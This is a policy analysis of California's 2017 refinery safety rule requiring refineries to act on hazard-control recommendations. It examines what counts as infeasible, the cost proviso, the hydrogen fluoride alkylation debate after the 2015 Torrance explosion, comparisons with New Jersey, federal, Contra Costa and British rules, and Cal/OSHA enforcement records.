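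Inherent safety measures also go through two judgements of feasibility, not the single one that the shorthand implies. The team decides which measures are feasible enough to recommend, and the employer then decides whether it agrees. The employer can reject a measure that the team thought feasible, but subsection (x) provides no way to restore one that the team wrongly considered infeasible. The rule expressly bars the employer from rejecting a measure solely because of cost, but this bar does not apply when the team omits a measure because it is expensive.

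### The parallel duty in CalARP Program 4

The CalARP rule has the same three grounds for refusing a recommendation, including the proviso on cost, and almost the same wording on substitutes. A refinery can therefore usually handle a recommendation once for both rules.

The Title 8 rule requires a team to deliver its findings "in a timely manner", while the CalARP rule gave the team 14 calendar days from completing them. WSPA called the 14-day limit arbitrary and said it ignored the time needed to write a report. Cal OES answered that two weeks was ample time to pass on completed findings.

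The two rules also set different standards for interim safeguards. The CalARP text that Cal OES proposed in 2016 required them to be "sufficient to prevent the potential for a major incident", while Title 8 requires them to protect employee safety and health. A refinery could satisfy the Title 8 wording by keeping workers away from a weak pipe, but that would not protect the neighbours if the pipe burst.

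The public can see some of the CalARP analyses. When a refinery designs a new process, it must send the HCA report to the local agency, which posts it online within 30 days with trade secrets protected. The BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups, wanted the same for HCAs of recommendations about possible major incidents, but Cal OES declined. As a result, most HCAs of existing equipment stay inside the refinery unless an agency or an employee asks for them, and this includes any that covered a pipe like the one at Richmond.

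CalEPA's *Final Proposed Regulation Text*, the 2026 amendments to the CalARP rule, adds a requirement that the HCA report explain why the team did not recommend a measure it had analysed. This would give an inspector something to examine in the third row of the table above, but not in the fourth. The amended section on employee participation also states that it does not oblige an owner to accept employee representatives' recommendations. Their proposals have legal force only if the team adopts them, and neither rule specifies how a divided team should decide.

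### Whether the duty changes what refineries do

The argument for the duty is that a refinery will carry out measures it would otherwise have postponed. This depends on whether teams recommend the best measures they can find, whether refusing in writing is harder than doing nothing, and whether someone who can object reads the refusal.

The duty gives teams a reason to be less candid. At Richmond, experts could freely ask for better steel because the request did not commit the company to anything. Under subsection (x), a recommendation can commit a refinery to major expenditure at the next turnaround. Managers who want to avoid the expense have most to gain by acting before the team makes its recommendation. They could press the team to call the measure infeasible, to choose something cheaper or to recommend only that the refinery "consider" it.

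The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, estimated for the state that HCAs would cost all of California's refineries together $12.7 million a year. WSPA objected that most refineries had left out the cost of carrying out the recommendations, which it said could be 20 times the stated figure. Cal OES thought it premature to estimate the cost of hypothetical recommendations.

Some invented figures show how the duty could fail if it makes the team recommend fewer measures. Suppose a team knows of ten worthwhile measures. With no duty to act, it recommends all ten and the refinery carries out three. With the duty, the refinery carries out 90 per cent of what the team recommends. If caution reduces the list to five, the refinery carries out 4.5 measures on average, which is still an improvement. If the list shrinks to three, it carries out 2.7, fewer than before. In both cases the share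 of recommendations carried out rises from 30 to 90 per cent, so a high completion rate is weak evidence that the duty is working.

Several features of the rule make it harder to keep a measure off the list. The team has to document its analysis of every option, and a union can choose the employees who take part. If an HCA team leaves out better steel, a damage mechanism review team may still recommend it, and so may the investigators of a later accident. Managers would have to influence all of these teams, some of which include specialists whose job is to find such problems. But the same company employs most of the people involved, and no outsider has to approve the list, so the argument is weakest where it relies on the teams' candour.

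Writing a refusal may also be easier than it seems. An engineer can draft one in a few days, while replacing a pipe may require a shutdown. The rule sets no standard of proof for "demonstrate", and the employer can act on its refusal without a regulator's approval. Chevron's planners had reasons each time they turned down a recommendation, and they could have written them down.

The closed list of grounds makes refusing a recommendation harder. The planners refused because inspection data did not show an urgent need, which is not a permitted ground. They would have had to claim that the experts had made a factual error, and the experts could have replied in writing that the data came from the wrong parts of the pipe. A refusal also leaves evidence that the company knew about the hazard, which a manager might not want on file if the pipe later failed. This should deter weak refusals more than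 sound ones.

The deterrent works only if somebody reads the refusals. Refineries do not routinely send them to Cal/OSHA, which has to request them, and few people outside the company could judge a dispute about corrosion rates. CalARP makes HCA reports public, but even these need not show what the owner later decided, because their required contents end with the team's recommendations.

The Standards Board wanted HCA reports partly to make it possible to assess how far employers "accept, alter, or reject" recommendations. It also noted that Cal/OSHA can obtain the documents without opening a formal inspection. How often inspectors do so depends on enforcement practice.

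The team members inside the refinery are probably the most reliable readers of a refusal, because they receive each one automatically, they know the equipment, and they or their union can take a poor one to Cal/OSHA. Under subsection (x), the Richmond staff who wanted the pipe replaced would have received the company's reasons in writing and had a chance to answer. But none of them used the informal appeal available to them, so they might not have challenged their employer under the rule either.

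## What counts as infeasible

A refinery can reject a recommendation that is factually sound and relevant to process safety only by showing that it is infeasible. Under the 2017 rule, a measure is *feasible* if the refinery can carry it out "in a successful manner" and within "a reasonable period of time", given technological, legal, economic, social, environmental, health, and safety factors. The same definition governs how far an HCA team must go in recommending inherent safety measures and whether a refinery may miss a deadline.

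The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board explained only that the definition sets the standard for developing and carrying out recommendations and clarifies "the factors that may be considered". It did not rank the factors or say how serious an obstacle has to be.

### What each factor could excuse

A refinery's strongest grounds for refusing a measure are technological. It can reasonably decline to be the first in the world to run a process at full scale. However, the HCA team has to document what the industry has already "achieved in practice", so its report may contain evidence against such a refusal.

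A legal obstacle is also fairly easy to check. Another regulation might forbid the new equipment, or an agency might refuse a permit for it. A permit the refinery has not yet applied for is a weaker excuse, because it may only delay the work.

The Board says a refinery can justify a delay if, for example, it cannot obtain a material before the turnaround in which it planned to install it. The refinery must still install the material as soon as it can. A project that would take decades might fail the "reasonable period" test, but the rule does not specify a number of years.

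The word "successful" may matter as much as any of the listed factors. If a safer process works but makes 10 per cent less petrol, the company might call it a failure. The rule's stated purpose is to reduce the risk of major incidents, so a modest loss of output should not count as failure, but a process that could not make saleable fuel would be hard to call a success.

A refinery can reject a measure on health and safety grounds if it creates a new danger, such as months of welding beside a running unit. It can reject one on environmental grounds if it adds to emissions or waste. Social factors are the vaguest, and could include lost jobs, higher petrol prices or years of construction traffic. Economic factors include the price of the equipment, the production lost during installation, and the refinery's ability to compete afterwards.

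Most of these factors can also count in favour of a measure. A toxic release harms health and the environment, and people living next to a refinery have a social interest in avoiding a release. An employer who lists only the factors that favour refusal has not taken them all into account.

The refinery rule's wording closely follows the definition of "feasible" in the guidelines for California's environmental review law, which requires public agencies to consider less damaging alternatives to a project. The guidelines' definition omits health and safety. In *Citizens of Goleta Valley v. Board of Supervisors* (1988), a state appeals court held that an alternative is not infeasible merely because it costs more or earns less. The extra cost must be severe enough to make the project impractical. The case is a useful guide to the refinery rule but does not settle its meaning, because it concerned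 a public agency's decision about a proposed project.

The parties settled WSPA's two lawsuits over the refinery rules, so neither case reached a final judgment that could have given a more direct answer. The California Department of Industrial Relations lists voluntary dismissals of both cases in September 2024.

### Cost and the word "solely"

The rule adds that a finding of infeasibility "shall not be based solely on cost". The Board explained that cost alone "is not a sufficient basis" for rejecting a recommendation and that teams must assess the whole range of factors. It did not say how much the other factors must contribute when cost is one of the reasons.

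A refinery would most plainly violate the rule if it refused to install new pipe and gave as its reason that it would rather not spend the $5 million. It could add that the work would lengthen the turnaround by three weeks, but if the only harm from the extra weeks is lost sales, the refinery is still objecting only to the cost.

One way to test a refusal to implement a measure is to ask whether the reasons for it would still apply if someone else paid. They would if the necessary material does not exist or the law forbids the change. If every difficulty would disappear, the refusal is based solely on cost, even if other factors are cited.

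The harder cases are those where cost and another factor both weigh against a measure. On a strict reading, the other factor would have to make the measure infeasible by itself. That is difficult to reconcile with the text, because the definition requires employers to consider economic factors and the proviso bars only refusals based "solely" on cost. On the loosest reading, an employer could avoid the proviso by citing any second reason. The most sensible reading is that cost can be the deciding factor, but only if the other obstacle is real and substantial. The rule does not state this, so a company and an inspector could reasonably disagree about whether a measure is infeasible.

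Comparing cost with benefit raises a similar problem. A refinery might argue that a measure would cost $50 million and barely reduce the risk, and that this objection is about safety as well as money. Britain's "reasonably practicable" test allows this comparison. If California's rule allowed it too, the proviso would have almost no effect, since an employer could restate any complaint about cost as one about poor value. Cal OES also refused to let refinery owners reject measures they considered unnecessary, which suggests that the state did not want this argument to succeed.

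Very large costs are different because they can affect more than the company's finances. If a project would force a refinery to close, workers would lose their jobs and drivers might pay more for fuel, so the refusal would rest on social factors as well as cost. The proviso is therefore less strict about enormous expenses than about moderate ones. This is sensible, since a rule that closed refineries by accident would not last long. But it also gives companies a reason to exaggerate, because they can more easily justify refusing a measure that would be ruinous than one that would only be expensive.

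The state made a similar argument in its 2017 reasons for the parallel rule, which CalEPA publishes. Cal OES rejected the British-style safety case as "largely infeasible" because of the resources it would require from regulators. Cal/OSHA had 10 refinery inspectors for the whole state and would have needed an estimated 10 for each of 14 refineries. A refinery that gave only that kind of reason would risk violating the proviso, although a shortage of qualified inspectors is not purely a matter of money.

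Elsewhere in the same document, Cal OES guarded against companies exploiting a judgement left to them, but the definition of feasible has no comparable protection. A draft required a damage mechanism review if a major change "will" introduce a new kind of damage. Cal OES changed "will" to "may" because a refinery could otherwise avoid the review by asserting that it did not believe the change would do so.

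### Hydrogen fluoride and the Torrance near miss

The hardest test of the definition is probably hydrogen fluoride (HF, or hydrofluoric acid). Some refineries use it as the catalyst in alkylation, which joins small hydrocarbon molecules into larger ones to make a high-octane component of petrol. The process depends on the acid, so a refinery cannot remove it as it would a faulty valve.

HF can turn to vapour at about 70°F and form a toxic cloud that stays close to the ground, according to LAist. In April 2018, the California Attorney General's Office (2018) warned that a sudden release could be catastrophic for refinery workers and tens of thousands of nearby residents. It said only two California refineries used HF for alkylation, one in Torrance, then owned by PBF, and Valero's in the Wilmington district of Los Angeles. About 50 refineries nationwide used it at the time.

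Both California refineries use *modified* HF, which contains an additive meant to reduce exposure if the acid escapes. They keep a great deal of it. In February 2019, slides from South Coast AQMD (2019), the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles region, gave these approximate volumes:

| Refinery | In storage | In the acid settlers of the alkylation unit |
|---|---|---|
| Valero, Wilmington | 55,000 gallons | 7,000 gallons |
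| Torrance | 25,000 gallons | 12,000 gallons |

The Torrance refinery came close to a release on 18 February 2015, when ExxonMobil owned it. The accident began in a different part of the plant, the fluid catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases Final Report into 2015 Explosion at ExxonMobil Refinery in Torrance* (2017), a badly worn valve failed to keep hydrocarbons out of the side of the unit that contained air. The hydrocarbons reached an electrostatic precipitator, a pollution-control device, and exploded there.

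The blast scattered catalyst dust up to a mile away. Claims Journal's *Federal Board Says 2015 California Refinery Blast Was Preventable* (2017) reported that it also threw an 80,000-pound piece of equipment to within feet of the unit that held the modified HF. The debris narrowly missed a tank holding tens of thousands of pounds of the acid. The CSB had said earlier that a release could have caused "serious injury or death to many community members".

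The CSB asked ExxonMobil what safeguards it had against an HF release, but the company did not respond, so the agency could not fully examine them. This matters for judging feasibility because the case for keeping HF depends largely on whether those safeguards would work. They would also have to work after an explosion elsewhere in the refinery, which might damage the alarms, pumps or water supply they rely on. Switching to a less volatile catalyst would reduce the hazard without relying on that equipment.

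Near misses are weaker evidence than accidents. The tank did not break, so nobody can know how much acid would have escaped or how many people it would have reached. But the event rules out the argument that good management of the alkylation unit is enough to keep the acid contained.

### The alternatives and their cost

Sulfuric acid is the established alternative, and other California refineries already use it for alkylation. It is much less prone to form a toxic cloud at ordinary temperatures, but it is still dangerous. The Standards Board wrote that a refinery that switched to it would need suitable procedures and protective equipment for its workers.

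Two newer technologies use neither liquid HF nor liquid sulfuric acid. Solid acid catalysts stay inside the reactor, and a plant in Shandong, China, began using one commercially in 2015. Ionic liquids are salts that are liquid at low temperatures and produce hardly any vapour. In 2021 Chevron replaced the HF unit at its Salt Lake City refinery with an ionic liquid unit, so refiners can no longer say this has never been done. Both technologies have a much shorter record than sulfuric acid, however, and the Salt Lake City refinery is smaller than Torrance.

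The cost of conversion is disputed. In 2018 the air district's staff estimated that switching to sulfuric acid would cost roughly $300 million to $600 million. In a fact sheet, the campaign group Communities for a Better Environment (CBE, 2019) challenged claims that a phase-out in Los Angeles would cost nearly $1 billion and force the two refineries to close. It said US refineries had published actual costs of only $100 million to $400 million.

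These figures may be closer than they appear. If the $1 billion covered both refineries and each published cost was for one, converting both would cost $200 million to $800 million by the published figures. Conversion is a major investment on any of these figures, but a claim that it would force a refinery to close would need evidence about the refinery's profits as well as the price of the equipment.

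After the Torrance explosion, the refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year, which raised petrol prices and cost California drivers an estimated $2.4 billion, at least four times the staff's estimate for conversion. Residents could cite this figure as evidence of what refinery accidents cost the public, although replacing HF would not have prevented that explosion. Refiners could use it to show how much drivers would lose if conversion forced a refinery to close.

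### How the phase-out ended

The air district first tried to end the use of HF in April 1991. Its original Rule 1410 gave refineries seven years, until 1998, to phase out the acid unless they could meet a performance standard, and it required interim controls. After a lawsuit, the court upheld the district's authority to phase out HF but struck down the rule because of a procedural error.

The district returned to the question after the Torrance explosion and began meetings on possible regulation in 2017. In 2018 a committee of its board favoured additional safety measures over a ban. According to South Coast AQMD's *PR 1410 Working Group Meeting #10* (2019), staff told the full board in February 2019 that a release was unlikely but would have severe consequences. They presented stronger safeguards, a performance standard and a possible phase-out, either by rule or through an agreement with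 the refineries.

Residents and campaigners thought a performance standard would let the refineries keep using the acid indefinitely. In January 2019, CBE (2019) and allied groups urged the board to require a phase-out within four years, and said that relying on standards, testing and modelling had already failed. Muratsuchi (2019), who represented Torrance in the State Assembly, also asked for a phase-out, but wanted agreements with each refinery that would avoid permanent closures and job losses.

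The refineries based their case on the modified acid, better safeguards and the consequences of a forced conversion. The case had some merit, because the probability of a large release was low, the money for conversion could have paid for other safety work, and a closure would have harmed people who had no part in the decision. On 30 August 2019 both companies offered to install significant voluntary improvements at their alkylation units. The Torrance Refinery Action Alliance (2019), a residents' group, objected that the companies were doing so in exchange for an end to any rule or binding agreement.

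A week later, the board voted to accept the offers and dropped the attempt at stronger regulation, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Air board kills regulation of dangerous refinery acid* (2019). The residents had the better argument about enforcement. A voluntary improvement might reduce the risk as much as a compulsory one, but the district had given up its main way of getting anything more.

South Coast AQMD's web page on the subject still refers to the two refineries "that use MHF", its abbreviation for the modified acid.

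### Would the 2017 rule require a replacement?

The definition of feasible does not exempt a refinery's core technology. A refinery's own HCA team can recommend a catalyst, and the employer must then treat that like any other recommendation. The Standards Board wrote that the rule "does not mandate the use of specific technologies or equipment", but this means only that the state will not choose the catalyst.

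For an alkylation unit, the team would have to consider sulfuric acid because other refineries use it. Any team that has carried out or revalidated its analysis since 2021 should also have considered ionic liquids. How the team describes the hazard affects what the employer can do. If the team describes it as a toxic HF cloud, replacing the HF eliminates the hazard and is a first order measure. If the team describes it as exposure to a dangerous acid, switching to sulfuric acid only reduces the hazard and is a second order measure. The employer could then propose a different second order measure, such as keeping less HF on site, and argue that it is an equivalent substitute.

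Technology would be a poor reason for the employer to claim that replacement was infeasible. Lack of time would not be a much better one, since the district allowed seven years in 1991 and campaigners proposed four in 2019. A refinery might not finish by its next turnaround, but that would justify a later deadline with interim safeguards rather than a refusal to replace.

The new hazards of sulfuric acid deserve more weight. In its 2026 reasons for amending the parallel rule, CalEPA kept wording under which an HCA team must consider every process safety hazard a measure may affect and select the measures it judges most effective against all of them. The Los Angeles City Fire Department, which helps enforce that rule, feared this would let teams recommend less inherently safe measures if they documented their reasons. CalEPA disagreed, saying the order of priority still applied. A team could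 therefore count the dangers of sulfuric acid against it, but would have to compare them with the danger of a toxic cloud reaching a city.

The employer's best argument would be that conversion would cost so much that the refinery would close. If the employer had good evidence of this, its refusal would probably satisfy the proviso, because the loss of jobs and fuel supply goes beyond cost. A high estimate from a contractor would be weak support on its own. But an inspector would need access to the company's finances and some expertise in refinery economics to judge whether the evidence was good enough.

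The rule is therefore unlikely to force a refinery to replace HF, although it could. The team would have to recommend replacement first, and the cost proviso does not apply to the team's judgement. The events of 2019 also suggest this, since the district was still considering a separate phase-out nearly two years after the 2017 rule took effect. They are only modest evidence, because refineries did not have to complete their first HCAs until October 2020.

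The reports themselves would be better evidence. Both refineries had to finish analysing their existing processes by October 2022, so each should have a report that considers alternatives to HF. But CalARP does not require refineries to publish reports on existing units, and residents have no automatic right to read them.

Better pipe metal is a much easier case. The table compares a typical replacement of corroding carbon steel with a switch from HF to sulfuric acid:

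| Factor | Chromium steel pipe | Sulfuric acid in place of HF |
|---|---|---|
| Technological | Refineries already use it | Refineries already use it, but conversion means rebuilding much of the unit |
| Time | Usually one turnaround | Several years |
| Health and safety | Ordinary risks of maintenance work | Removes the toxic HF cloud but adds other acid hazards |
| Legal | Rarely an obstacle | May need new permits |
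| Social | Little effect outside the refinery | Protects neighbours, but could threaten jobs and fuel supply if the refinery closed |
| Economic | Modest for a single line | Hundreds of millions of dollars |

For the pipe, cost is often the only serious objection, and under the rule cost alone does not make a measure infeasible. Chevron's planners could not have refused the Richmond replacement as infeasible just because they preferred to spend the turnaround budget elsewhere. For HF, the company can argue infeasibility on almost every factor.

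Some improvements to an HF unit don't require replacing it. In 2019 Valero's Wilmington refinery stored about eight times as much acid as its settlers held, while Torrance stored about twice as much as its own settlers held. Storing less would be a second order measure, and Torrance's smaller reserve suggests that a refinery can operate with less. Valero might reply that more frequent deliveries would put more acid on the roads. That is a legitimate safety objection, but Valero would have to support it with evidence about deliveries and could not simply cite the cost of replacing the whole unit.

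## Weaker and different duties in other chemical safety rules

New Jersey requires companies to look for safer technology but not to adopt it. According to the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary* (2010), a refinery that used hydrogen fluoride (HF) told the state that it could switch to sulfuric acid or modified HF, but that either change would cost too much. The rule allowed it to refuse on those grounds. In California, cost alone would not have justified the refusal if the refinery's HCA team had recommended the switch.

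Chemical safety rules differ in who must analyse, whether anyone must then act, what excuses a failure to act, and who sees the reasons:

| Rule | Who must analyse | What they must then do | What excuses inaction | Who sees the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2017 | Refineries | Carry out the team's recommendations | Factual error, irrelevance, or infeasibility beyond cost alone | The team, and Cal/OSHA if it asks |
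| Contra Costa County and Richmond | Refineries and chemical plants | Adopt safer systems as far as feasible | Infeasibility, shown to the county's satisfaction | The county |
| New Jersey, 2008 | Sites with enough of a listed toxic or explosive substance | Nothing | No excuse needed | The state |
| Federal, 2024 | Refineries and chemical manufacturers | Adopt at least one measure, at higher-risk sites only | Impracticability beyond cost alone | The agency running the programme |
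| Britain, 1974 | All employers | Take every reasonably practicable precaution | Cost grossly out of proportion to the risk | The regulator, at the most hazardous sites |

### Contra Costa County and Richmond

Contra Costa County passed its ordinance in January 1999. *Applying Inherently Safer Systems*, a conference paper on the county's experience, describes the accidents that led to it. Three of them killed six people in total, and more than 20,000 people sought medical attention after one release. According to *Regulating Inherent Safety*, no other US jurisdiction had yet required refineries and chemical plants to review inherent safety and make changes based on the review. Richmond adopted matching requirements in 2002, and Contra Costa Health regulates Chevron's refinery under the city's version.

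The ordinances are broader than the 2017 rule in that they apply to any feasible safer system, whether or not a team has recommended it. A company that considers a system infeasible must also produce enough evidence to satisfy the county, and cannot rely solely on lower profits or higher costs. The 2017 rule only requires the employer to put its case in writing.

The county also receives more of the analysis. According to Benicia Independent's *Comparison Chart* of the ordinance and CalARP Program 4, the ordinance gives companies 30 days to submit each completed review. They have a year, or until the next turnaround, to carry out PHA recommendations, while the state rules allow 30 months for work that needs no shutdown. These requirements did not help at Richmond in 2009, because Chevron's review did not propose a safer system.

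During a revision of the ordinance, a resident asked how a company could call a safety investment unaffordable while its chief executive received millions in bonuses. Contra Costa Health considered requiring a company that refused a safer system on financial grounds to add other safeguards that reduced the risk at least as much. Subsection (x) of the 2017 rule has no such requirement. The requirement is a good idea because a company that only wanted to save money would gain less by claiming infeasibility.

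### New Jersey's reviews

New Jersey first required reviews of chemical plants in 2005, through a state task force on domestic security. In 2008 it extended them to every site covered by its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act, including refineries, waterworks, power stations and food plants that use ammonia for refrigeration.

The analysis is demanding. Under the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Guidance for Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act (TCPA) Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Review* (2012), a team of experts must identify all commercially available alternatives that would reduce or eliminate the potential for a release. The state recommends including an operator on the team but does not require it.

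New Jersey defines "feasible" almost as California does, but omits social factors and the need to finish within a reasonable time. A company must justify every finding of infeasibility with figures as well as argument, and an economic objection needs a cost-benefit analysis. If the company fails to justify the finding, the alternative counts as feasible, but the company can still decline to adopt it.

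New Jersey therefore requires reasons that the 2017 rule does not. A company must list each alternative it found and justify calling any of them infeasible, but it does not have to explain why it declined a feasible one.

Governor Jon Corzine had pledged to require safer technology. PEER, an environmental group that represents public employees, objected that the rules made adopting it voluntary. It reported that the chemical industry praised the rules and plant workers' unions condemned them.

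The state has published results for two rounds of reviews:

| | Reports reviewed by January 2010 | Reports from 2016 to mid-2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites reporting | 85 | 91 |
| Sites that adopted or scheduled new measures | 41 (48%) | 37 (41%) |
| New measures | 143 | 118 |
| Sites that stopped using a listed substance | 2 | 0 |

The two sites that stopped using a listed substance were water treatment plants, which replaced chlorine with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach. In the same round, one chemical plant began making acetylene on site instead of storing it in bulk. The later results in the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary/Update* (2022) include a switch to more corrosion-resistant metal for pipes, the kind of change Chevron's inspector had wanted at Richmond.

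Many of the other measures would not count as inherently safer in California. They include leak detectors and automatic shut-offs, which are active safeguards, and pipe labels, which are procedural at best. Only two of the four refineries in the first round adopted anything new, and the state's examples of what they adopted were labelling valves and equipment and revising procedures. The state's table lists ten measures for those refineries, while its text gives six.

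The figures come from the companies and include measures that a site had only scheduled. *Inherently Safer Technology Implementation* (Atay and Komosinsky, 2012) nonetheless described all 143 measures in the state's first-round count as implemented. There is also no comparison group of similar plants without reviews. Some sites would have bought new leak detectors anyway, so the figures cannot show how many measures the reviews caused.

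In both rounds, a few companies found further measures but rejected them, mainly for economic reasons. Several food plants, for example, considered replacing ammonia with carbon dioxide refrigeration but decided against it because of the cost of a complete new system. In the later round, they also cited new hazards, such as higher operating pressures. Under California's standard, those hazards might have justified the refusal.

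### The federal rule and its proposed repeal

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the Risk Management Program, which covers about 11,740 sites that hold dangerous chemicals. In 2017 the EPA required some of these sites to analyse safer technology, but it repealed the requirement in 2019 after finding that accident rates in places with similar rules were no lower than the national rate.

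EPA later gave that comparison little weight, because New Jersey had only zero to two accidents a year in the relevant industries. With so few accidents, even a large effect can be hard to detect. If the sites would average one accident a year without a rule, and a rule halves that rate, the expected total over five years falls from five to two and a half. But even if the rule did nothing, the total would be two or fewer about one time in eight by chance.

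EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2024) restored the analysis and added a duty to act. The amended regulation, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Process hazard analysis* (2024), requires refineries and chemical manufacturers to consider safer designs first, then passive, active and procedural measures. Three groups must go further:

- sites within a mile of another refinery or chemical manufacturer that the programme covers
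- refineries that use HF for alkylation
- sites that have had a reportable accident since their last PHA.

These sites must assess whether each safer design is practicable. They must then adopt at least one safer design or passive measure, or a combination of active and procedural measures that reduces risk at least as much as a passive measure. If they adopt no safer design and no passive measure is practicable, one active measure is enough. If no active measure is practicable either, they can adopt a procedural one.

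An owner that does not adopt a passive or active measure must convince the agency that the measure is impracticable, and cannot rely solely on reduced profits or increased costs. The regulation does not require the same proof for safer designs, so a refinery could build a blast wall and keep using HF even if its own study found that a safer catalyst was practicable. In California, the refinery could not substitute a blast wall for the catalyst if the HCA team had recommended the catalyst.

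EPA's 2022 proposal had been even weaker. According to Primatech, a process safety consultancy, it would have let owners decline a safer design because of its cost. EPA then decided that owners gave too much weight to initial costs and that leaving the choice to them could reduce risk too little.

EPA has since proposed removing both the duty to act and the practicability study, and requiring analysis only for new processes (*Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, published 24 February 2026). About 1,500 existing plants would no longer have to do the analysis, according to E&E News' *EPA targets Biden-era chemical accident prevention regs*. EPA could still seek safer technology through enforcement action against sites with poor safety programmes.

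EPA took comments on the proposal until 10 April 2026. The proposal does not change the law, so the 2024 duties fall due on 10 May 2027 unless a final rule removes them first. States and industry groups have also challenged the 2024 rule in court. Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* identifies the case as *State of Oklahoma v. EPA*.

The case for repeal rests largely on cost. EPA estimates that the sites with a duty to act would spend $208.9 million a year on the analyses and resulting measures. From 2014 to 2023, accidents at those sites caused an average of $277.6 million a year in measured damage. The duties would therefore have to prevent about 75 per cent of that damage to pay for themselves, and EPA knows of no data suggesting that they would prevent even half of it.

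This overstates how much damage the duties would have to prevent, because the damage figure omits some serious losses. In 2024 EPA cited data from Marsh, a risk consultancy, suggesting that lost production typically costs two or three times as much as property damage. It also cited a study that found accidents with effects beyond the site lowered nearby house prices by 2 to 3 per cent. If the omitted losses only equalled the measured ones, the duties would have to prevent about 38 per cent of the damage, which is still a lot to expect from a rule that may require only one new measure at each site.

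EPA also argued that most HF refineries manage the acid well. Sites with HF averaged about 0.03 accidents a year, a lower rate than sites with any of several other chemicals. But the main danger of HF is a rare, very large release, and a low rate of ordinary accidents is weak evidence about that risk. The debris at Torrance, for example, narrowly missed the tank and released no HF.

### Britain's test and Washington's rule

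The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) wanted the county ordinance, like the state rule, to reduce the risk of major accidents to "as low as reasonably practicable". According to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*, county staff said they already required this, but the CSB noted that the written requirements for safeguards did not go as far as "the greatest extent feasible".

In Britain the duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had already applied this test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death. It compared the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and allowed an employer to omit a precaution only if these were grossly disproportionate to the risk.

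Some invented figures show how this differs from an ordinary cost-benefit test. Suppose better pipe would cut the chance of a major fire from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 10,000, the pipe would last 20 years, and a fire would do £100 million of harm. The expected benefit is:

(0.001 − 0.0001) × 20 × £100 million = £1.8 million.

If the pipe costs £3 million, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the employer should probably still install it, because the cost is less than twice the benefit. If it costs £50 million, nearly 28 times the benefit, the employer has a good case for refusing. The law sets no fixed ratio, so cases between these are open to argument.

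A British employer can openly argue that a measure is poor value. But its duty does not depend on a recommendation, so an employer that never considered better steel can still be guilty of failing to install it. In a criminal case, the employer must also prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

Operators of the most hazardous British sites must also send the regulator a safety report, much as they would under the safety case regime that California declined to adopt.

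Washington State's refinery rule is closer to California's. The state wrote it after an explosion killed seven workers at Tesoro's Anacortes refinery in 2010, and it includes a hierarchy of hazard controls analysis. The rule took effect in December 2024, so there is not yet much evidence of its results.

### What a binding duty adds and what it costs

New Jersey's figures suggest that many companies will adopt cheap improvements after a review, even if nobody can force them to. A binding duty matters most for measures that a company knows about and could carry out but does not want to pay for. There are probably few such measures, but they include some of the most valuable, such as replacing HF. California's rule makes them harder to refuse because it bars the excuse that New Jersey companies gave most often.

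EPA estimated costs of $208.9 million a year for sites with a duty to act. Of that, $168.7 million was for safety measures, and the remaining 19 per cent was for analysis and practicability studies. A company that objects to the cost of a binding duty is therefore objecting mostly to the cost of the safety measures.

The loss of candour is harder to measure. EPA argued in 2026 that a duty to act might lead HF refineries to limit "their consideration of more costly options", even if those options would prevent more accidents. EPA gave no data, but California's duty creates the same incentive. New Jersey's duty avoids it because a company there can call an expensive measure feasible and still decline it.

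This argument applies better to California's rule than to the 2024 federal rule that EPA wants to repeal. Under the federal rule, a refinery that has adopted one passive measure can describe a safer catalyst as practicable without having to install it. Companies have less reason to hide expensive options under that rule only because they have less reason to adopt them.

EPA's proposal would provide some of the missing evidence. Owners of new processes would report which kinds of safer design they considered, which they adopted and why they rejected the rest. But they would have no duty to act on the analysis, so their reports could not show whether such a duty makes companies less candid.

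## Compliance, enforcement and accidents since 2017

California's refineries have had a binding duty since October 2017, so their experience should help settle whether such a duty works. The public can find out how often Cal/OSHA cites refineries and how much it fines them, but not how many measures the analysis teams have recommended or how many the refineries have refused.

### Inspectors and their powers

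Cal/OSHA's Process Safety Management Unit inspects refineries and chemical plants that handle large quantities of toxic and flammable materials, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 966 (Gonzalez)* (2026). Under a 2014 state law, a refinery must give Cal/OSHA access to the site and specified documents on request, and by 15 September each year it must send a schedule of the next year's planned turnarounds. The schedule helps Cal/OSHA enforce subsection (x), because a measure that needs a shutdown falls due at the next turnaround. Inspectors can ask before that date which recommendations the refinery intends to carry out.

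Local agencies such as Contra Costa Health and the Los Angeles City Fire Department can examine many of the same analyses when they enforce the CalARP rule.

Each refinery has many process units, and each unit needs several kinds of study. Cal/OSHA had 10 refinery inspectors in 2017, who could have read only a sample of these studies closely. Legislators also questioned Cal/OSHA's leaders for four hours after a critical state audit of the agency's wider performance, according to Cal-OSHA Reporter, a trade newsletter.

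Inspection records for two refineries give some idea of how often inspectors visit. At Chevron's El Segundo refinery, near Los Angeles, Cal/OSHA opened 13 inspections between October 2017 and October 2025, according to *Chevron U.S.A., Inc*, a compilation of US Labor Department data. Of the six planned inspections, two covered only records, one is labeled "No Inspection", and only one was complete in scope. The complete inspection, in March 2023, found 10 violations and led to $19,330 in penalties.

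FastDOL's *Martinez Refining Company LLC* lists 28 inspections of PBF Energy's Martinez refinery in Contra Costa County between June 2020 and April 2026. Three were planned, and complaints, accidents, referrals and related cases prompted the rest. One planned inspection opened on 9 January 2025, about three weeks before a major fire. It found four minor violations and led to $1,290 in penalties, though it may not have covered the part of the refinery that burned.

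Martinez has therefore had planned inspections about as often as Chevron's Richmond refinery did before the 2012 fire, when Cal/OSHA made three in about six and a half years. Oversight may be more thorough now, because the Richmond visits were brief and a modern one may take far longer. But most visits still follow a complaint or an accident, and neither is likely to lead an inspector to a quiet dispute about pipe metal.

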